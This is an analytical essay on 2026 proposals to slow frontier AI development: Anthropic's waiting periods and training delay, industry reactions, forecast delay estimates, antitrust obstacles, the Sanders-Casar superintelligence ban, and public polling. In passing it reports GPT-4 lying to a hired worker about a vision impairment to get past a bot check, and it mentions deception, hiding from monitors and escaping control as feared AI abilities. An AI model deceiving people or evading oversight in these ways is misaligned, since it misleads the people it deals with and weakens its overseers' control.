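1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
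3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once. The idea comes partly from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the government would also control the overall pace of the frontier. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.

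The speed limit, the most concrete of these proposals, would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to keep companies well short of what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human intervening or understanding the process. He doesn't want to forbid companies from using AI to write routine code and make their chips more efficient, as they have for years. He compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

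Lifland supports the waiting period but disagrees with Amodei about the overall pace. Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would cap the computing power companies use for AI research. One advantage of a cap is that inspectors can measure computing power, whereas experts can argue for months about whether a model is safe enough.

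In the same November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. These are good reasons to oppose a permanent ban or a long halt by democracies alone. They are much weaker against a temporary halt that China also joined, because nobody would gain a lead and people would still get the benefits later.

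Amodei's distinction between pacing and pausing is also less sharp in practice. His waiting period is a narrow pause. Anthropic's delay of a large training run, which he announced in the same essay, is a pause too, though a short one by a single company.

### What the other leaders said

Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly alongside other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). His public reply to Amodei began, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Gupta's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow* (2026) quotes him as adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He also promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*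 (2026) reported that he expected the shift to require some sacrifice and thought it worthwhile.

Two days later Altman explained in a post what OpenAI meant by pacing. The Chinese news service 财联社 translated the post in *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026). Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would continue to be fast. But he said competitive pressure did not excuse recklessness or letting capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring. He wanted governments to help with international coordination, and thought companies should first do what they could by themselves.

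Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". His agreement was no surprise, since he had signed the 2023 pause letter, but he did not commit his company to anything. Anthropic is also a major customer for his data centres.

Demis Hassabis, now the chair of Google DeepMind, was less enthusiastic about regulation. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that regulating something people do not yet fully understand would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, which would do more harm than having too few. He was speaking about regulation in general, not replying to Amodei. According to 程's (2026) Chinese account of the interview, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he also expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. If that timeline is right, governments that wait for a full understanding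 may have very little time left to act.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejected a slowdown. On 15 September he and Amodei spoke at a conference in San Francisco, where Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He repeated the point in an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

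Huang also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that only weeks earlier he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two positions are compatible if each laboratory decides for itself when to slow down. But a laboratory under commercial pressure may be the last to admit it has lost control, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, has its own reasons to want development to continue quickly.

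### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and taken several other steps, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* on the day of the second essay.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), said that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. A commenter on that post noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

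Finally, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This keeps criminals from using a powerful new tool against the public, but the company's own researchers can still use an unreleased model after the 14 days.

Dwarkesh Patel dislikes that gap between what companies use and what they sell. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he supports a waiting period but would let a model help build its successor only after the public had used it for at least 90 days. He thinks developers would learn much more about alignment that way. Under his rule, a company that held a model back because of misuse would also have to keep it out of its research, so caution about release would automatically slow development. But the rule would also give a company in a hurry a new reason to release a model before its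 filters were ready.

### How much time these measures would buy

Forecasters have estimated the effects using the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI speeding up AI research. Lifland estimated the effects on the arrival of dangerous capabilities, of AI that fully automates AI research, and of AI that at least matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

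| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Top-expert-level AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
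| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Top-expert-level AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and he thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the run that starts in January should benefit from what they learn. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model.

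Even a long wait before using a new model delays research less than one might expect, because researchers carry on with the last model they were allowed to use. Suppose a company's newest model doubles the speed of its research compared with using no AI, and the model from two months earlier makes it 1.8 times as fast. During a two-month wait, research that would take a month with the newest model takes about three days longer. The delay grows as progress accelerates. If the newest model made research five times as fast and the older one only three times, the same work would take 20 days longer.

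This also explains most of the difference between the estimates. In the table, a waiting period delays full automation by about its own length or slightly less, top-expert-level AI by about twice its length, and superintelligence by more than twice. Each late model delays the next, so later milestones are delayed more. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days therefore agrees fairly well with Lifland's figures, but this is weak evidence that either is right, since both rely on the same model of how AI research works.

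That model's forecast may be wrong by more than any of these delays. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) ran a variant of the model which assumed that AI would be much slower to learn which measured improvements have real value outside the laboratory. That one change moved the arrival of top-expert-level AI from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is about four times the longest delay in the table.

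Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If regulators compared each model only with the previous one, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time, and the modelled delays support their conclusion. An agency could lengthen the delay, but it would have to extend it far beyond 90 days.

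A panel of Swift Centre forecasters estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of all kinds, including laws, will delay top-expert-level AI by a year or more, as Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. The median delay in their combined forecast is about four months, close to what Lifland estimates a 60 to 90-day waiting period would achieve. The mean is about eight months because a small chance of a long delay raises the average.

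Some of the forecasters thought existing voluntary measures might already have caused a month of delay. They expected longer delays to require government action, which they thought more likely after an AI-caused catastrophe. They disagreed most about what would happen after the first year. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to a deal.

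### Competitors and commercial interest

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a company can't slow down very much by itself. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a 14-day waiting period would delay it by about four weeks, or a third of its lead, by the time top-expert-level AI arrived. A 60- to 90-day period would delay it by more than its entire lead. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic has adopted the short wait on its own and is asking legislators to impose the long one on everybody.

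Companies sometimes slow development without a law requiring it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But Berkowitz doubts that companies with so much money at stake will restrain themselves when they can't be sure their competitors will do the same. He also notes that Anthropic has wavered on whether it is worthwhile for one company to slow down alone.

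Critics suspect a slowdown would benefit the companies asking for it. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's case would "stop open source" and concentrate economic power in Anthropic. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this "pretty convenient", because the company would keep earning billions in revenue while its competitors stopped advancing. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, as Scientific American reported.

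President Trump, who also opposes a slowdown, made nearly the opposite point. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them if strongly enforced. Strict rules could hardly both ruin Anthropic and entrench it, so it is better to ask who would pay for each measure.

Anthropic's decisions to delay its own training and hold back new models while rivals sell theirs mainly hurt Anthropic, so they are hard to explain as a way to gain market share. They may help its reputation, though, and it announced them less than two weeks after its shares began trading. The suspicion of self-interest is more reasonable when a measure would mainly restrict others. A rule that made all companies wait would tend to keep them in their current order, with Anthropic near the top. The company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, has also asked the government to block sales of the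 most advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Such rules might still be wise, but legislators should not rely on Anthropic's word that they are.

### Agreements between competitors

If several companies agreed to slow down together, none would have to give up its position. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce or how fast they improve it. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver from the US government, and adds that in Europe companies have nobody to ask for one. Since 2004 the European Commission has expected companies to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption.

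In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in *Coordinated pausing* in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and tell the others, who would pause related work. They would resume only after taking adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but named antitrust law as one of its main obstacles.

Regulators have acted against somewhat similar agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Both cases concerned holding back a safeguard, whereas AI companies would be delaying the hazardous technology itself.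 A court may or may not give weight to that difference. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense when a society of engineers banned its members from competing on price.

Antitrust law is an obstacle only to agreements between companies. Anthropic can delay its own training without asking anyone, and if a law required every company to wait, they wouldn't need an agreement. American law also lets the president protect some voluntary agreements between competitors from antitrust claims for national defence, and the government used that power for medical supplies during the 2020 pandemic. Trump could do the same for AI, but he rejects slowing down.

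### Checking a voluntary slowdown

Competitors have little reason to trust a promise they can't check, and only people inside a company can easily see whether its researchers are using a new model before the 14 days are over. Amodei therefore treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more formal method. The company would send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one version early, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage.

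The design compares each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger the rule. The company could keep training the version it had filed. A stricter rule that also delayed training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Hashes would prove which weights a company had filed and when, but they would not reveal a model it had never filed, so an auditor would still need to see what the company's researchers were running. As long as access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it or limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's study of how quickly its models were improving.

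### Whether leaders pull others upward

Olle Häggström, who criticised Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence, thinks Anthropic's steps are far too small. He is right if the aim is to gain a year or two, because by the estimates of Lifland and of Gould and Bostock, the steps would together gain about a month.

Amodei would judge these slowdowns partly by their influence on other companies. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He accepts that a leading company has more influence over its rivals, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

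Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the recruitment effect believable but doubts that it justifies the race, because Anthropic's progress pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. This weakens the case for staying in front, since a company slightly behind would put less pressure on others.

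The best evidence for Amodei's view is that Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators within hours. But admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying its next model, and no leading laboratory stopped training in response to the 2023 letter. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly because it lets a company learn how such a rule works before a law makes everyone follow it. A harder test of the Race to the Top would be whether a competitor would copy a measure that shortened its own lead by several weeks.

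## Laws and lawsuits to ban superintelligence or halt development

A law would bind all AI companies at once, whereas a company that slows down on its own has to hope its competitors will do the same. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

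### What the bill would do

The bill bans two kinds of system as superintelligence, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. One is any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The other is any system that can plan humanity's destruction or loss of power and then bring it about. The definition the sponsors first announced, in Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It also included systems that match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

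The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits. The first, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and using it only inside a company would not be a defence.

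The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, the same limit PauseAI proposes. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before any public release.

This exit condition depends on whether the government is ready and could be met without solving alignment, but meeting it could still take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

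Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and work with the State Department on agreements to ban it abroad.

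Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But some people who share the sponsors' worries do not support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal with China, asked for "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

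The word "permanent" matters less than it seems, because Congress can repeal any statute. Marcus's other complaint is more serious. If the United States stopped alone, it could keep its lead for perhaps a year, and the bill's pause could easily last longer. Casar acknowledged objections to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary promises based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address how the United States should deal with China.

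The bill is unlikely to pass for now. Republicans control the present Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, but President Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto it.

Britain also has a bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The British bill could affect Google DeepMind, an important developer with headquarters in London, but Parliament seldom passes a bill that the government has not adopted. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles before any dedicated British AI law.

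### Would it outlaw the AI people already use?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the American bill would criminalise existing AI because of what future AI might do. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, in which they complained that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". This is almost word for word the first trait on the bill's list of precursor traits. The sponsors also said that models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, and the list includes hacking.

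The clause also covers models that "greatly accelerate" research, so it could apply to current models even if "automate" means automating the whole research process, which no model can yet do. METR estimates that AI is probably the main reason Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Reason grants that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but an engineer who lost that argument in court could face 20 years in prison.

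When Casar introduced the bill, he said it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. The bill would not pause spam filters or most medical software, but that does not answer Reason's complaint, which is about frontier models. The sponsors may accept the consequence, because they regard these abilities as dangerous. According to their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems.

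If so, the bill is much stricter than its description as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development, because the ban on precursor traits would remain after the pause ended. A company whose best model could greatly accelerate AI research would have to remove that ability, which would probably also make the model worse at ordinary programming. And because the bill uses the word "possess," the many Americans who have downloaded open-weight models that can hack might be breaking the law.

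Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. Including it makes sense because a model's abilities are hard to predict. A company could train a forbidden system without intending to, so a law that required intent would rarely catch anyone. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* goes further and calls for strict liability, under which a developer would be responsible even without being careless. That would be reasonable for fines but harsh for long prison sentences, unless the law described the offence so clearly that a careful developer could avoid it.

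### Banning something that nobody has built

Legislators have banned things that did not exist. In 2001, years before anyone cloned a monkey, the British Parliament made it a crime to place an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" in a woman. In 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in battle.

Both rules describe something a person can recognise beforehand. A doctor knows whether an embryo came from fertilisation, and an engineer knows what a laser is for. AI developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, so they may learn only then that they have broken a ban on some ability.

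The bill's wording makes this harder, because whether a system outperforms people at most mental work depends on which tasks are counted and which people it is compared with. The best models already do better than an average adult on exam questions across dozens of subjects, but they mostly do not on projects that take a skilled team several months. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement sets a much higher bar, since a system would have to outperform everyone at nearly everything.

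Casar used another definition in a clip that Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* transcribes, describing superintelligence as AI so powerful that it goes beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off". This is closer to what worries most supporters of a ban, but it would cover different systems. A system could beat every human expert and still shut down on command, while a less capable one might copy itself across the Internet and be very hard to remove.

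The bill's second definition, a system able to destroy or disempower humanity, cannot be tested directly. Evaluators could look only for precursor traits, the abilities a system would need to do this, such as hacking or hiding from monitors. The lawyer's essay recommends targeting precursors, arguing that a law defined by outcome comes too late and that nuclear treaties worked because they banned concrete precursors. Sanders and Casar follow this advice in part by listing traits. But whether something "could lead to" superintelligence is a prediction, which an inspector cannot measure the way they can measure enriched uranium.

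American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law that imposed longer sentences on people whose earlier crimes had involved "a serious potential risk" of injury. The law left judges to guess how much risk was enough. A defendant would probably challenge the phrase "could lead to" on the same grounds.

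Vague definitions do less damage in a law that requires testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Republican senator Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI and would bar developers from deploying a system unless they comply. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work alone for long periods, equal or surpass human thinking in most fields, and perhaps change itself to escape human control. This is no more precise than the Sanders-Casar definition, but a developer wrongly covered by Hawley's bill would face testing rather than a possible prison sentence.

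Another solution is to let a regulator keep the definition up to date. In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz examined a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The bill's "high-concern" category covered any system with a capability that could pose major security risks, and any system at or very near the frontier. An administrator could update the technical definitions, and Congress could overrule the changes. A category tied to the frontier does not become outdated as a fixed number does. However, a developer at the frontier would stay in the category even if its methods had become safe, and some developer is always at the frontier.

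### Compute, capability or activity

A law can limit how much compute developers use, what their models can do, or what people do with the models. The table applies these approaches to three examples. GPT-4 is no longer a leading model, but it illustrates the scope of each rule.

| What the law forbids | GPT-4 (2023) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Anthropic's best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^25 FLOP or more | Covered, at about twice the limit | Not covered, at just over half the limit | Almost certainly covered |
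| Beating humans at most tasks | Not covered | Probably not covered | Arguable |
| Being able to deceive people | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably not covered | Arguable | Probably covered |
| Using AI to build better AI | Only if someone uses it that way | Only if someone uses it that way | Covered as Anthropic uses them now |

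The compute limit is the clearest criterion, but it has the oddest results. It covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which is much more capable. The draft treaties rely on similar thresholds because both developers and inspectors can calculate the compute for a training run before it starts.

Unless the new department set a high threshold for deception, that trait alone would turn a ban on superintelligence into a ban on modern language models. Any fluent chatbot can write something false and persuasive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

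The European Union combines the first two approaches. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties such as testing and reporting incidents. A company can try to show that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can change the threshold or add a capable model below it. Sanders and Casar could do something similar. Their compute threshold and charter system would already determine when a company must ask for permission, and it would work better to have the department test for the precursor traits than to make them separate crimes.

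In March 2026, Sanders also proposed a U.S. Senate bill that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Construction sites are easy to identify, but new data centres also serve ordinary users, and the bill would not stop a company from training its next model on chips it already had.

### A ban on self-improvement

After METR published its findings on Anthropic in November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. Days later he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. He wants it to apply until people have better control of the situation, so he is proposing an open-ended pause, although his post called for a ban.

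One advantage of banning the use of AI models to build other models is that people know when they are doing it. Companies could keep and sell their existing models. The ban would also target the process most likely to leave governments without time to react.

It is hard to decide how much help from AI should count as recursive self-improvement. AI already writes code, designs experiments and produces training data at the leading companies. A ban on all of that would halt most of their research, while a ban only on research with no human involvement could let a company comply by having one person approve whatever the models proposed. When asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, but Reason notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

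Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is one way to make the idea precise. It regulates when a company may use a new model for research, so nobody has to decide whether a piece of code counts as self-improvement. But it would allow much more than Casar seems to want. A stricter version could lengthen the wait or limit the computing power AI research agents use. Either rule would need inspectors inside the companies, because the forbidden activity would look much like ordinary software work from outside.

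### Asking a judge to stop it

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, and other non-profits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

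California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice even if no other law forbids it. But a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice. Non-profits might be able to show this, since the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count the resources it diverted to fighting the practice as such a loss. They would then have to persuade a judge that building frontier AI is unfair even though no legislature has prohibited it.

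Courts have heard similar cases. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A judge dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court agreed that their fear was too speculative. Public Citizen has better evidence, because several of the AI companies' leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, whereas the physicists who built the collider insisted it was safe.

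In 1984, however, the activist Jeremy Rifkin and his allies persuaded a federal judge to block the first planned outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria, which scientists hoped would protect crops from frost. An appeals court upheld the order against that experiment, and the test did not take place until 1987. Rifkin won because officials had not done an adequate environmental review, which federal law required, so he did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. No federal law requires a comparable review before a company trains an AI model, so Public Citizen has a harder task.

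Even if the lawsuit succeeded, the problem of definition would arise again, because a court order has to tell the companies exactly what to stop. The judge would need to choose a compute threshold, a list of capabilities or a set of forbidden activities, and judges are less well equipped to do that than Congress or a specialised agency. The case may achieve more by forcing companies to hand over internal documents about the risks, if it reaches that stage.

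### Orders against one model and promises from six companies

Governments can avoid having to define superintelligence by restricting specific models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

Orders to withdraw a model from sale are fast, and officials can base them on evidence about a particular system. But they come after training, so they cannot prevent a company from creating a system it cannot contain. They also leave the developer free to train another model. If officials can issue and cancel these orders without explanation, companies may suspect that politics influences whose model is withdrawn.

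The Trump administration has preferred promises from companies over legislation. On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading technology companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

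| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, if Congress passes it | Voluntary |
| New training | Paused at 10^25 FLOP and above | Continues |
| Superintelligence | Banned with no end date | Allowed |
| Outside checks | Federal approval of plans and releases | Auditors that the companies hire |
| Punishment | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution of companies | None in the accord itself |

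Outside auditors could still be useful, since a later law would need people with experience checking AI companies. But Nvidia signed the accord, and its chief executive advises everyone to run as fast as they can, so signing evidently commits a company to very little restraint on pace.

### What the public wants

Fearing AI, wanting to slow it down and wanting to ban it are separate views, but campaigners often treat answers to questions about one as support for another.

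In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That figure combines people who are deeply worried with people who are mildly uneasy, and it does not show what either group wants legislators to do.

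In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. People who chose the rules may have been thinking about privacy as much as extinction.

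Support for a pause depends on what the pollster describes. In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter warning of profound risks. It then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69% said yes. The question included the leaders' warning but no opposing argument, and the proposed pause was short.

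The closest measure of public support for a ban comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. Its autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Because the 64% includes people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe, it cannot show majority support for a permanent ban.

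These opinions do not split strictly along party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, both oppose data centres. But when a data centre is planned nearby, people may care more about electricity bills than about superintelligence, and few polls ask what they would give up. A legislator can cite the existing poll results to support safety rules that slow AI down and, a little more cautiously, a halt that ends when AI is shown to be safe. The Sanders-Casar ban has no such end condition, and it could take away models that many of the people polled use.
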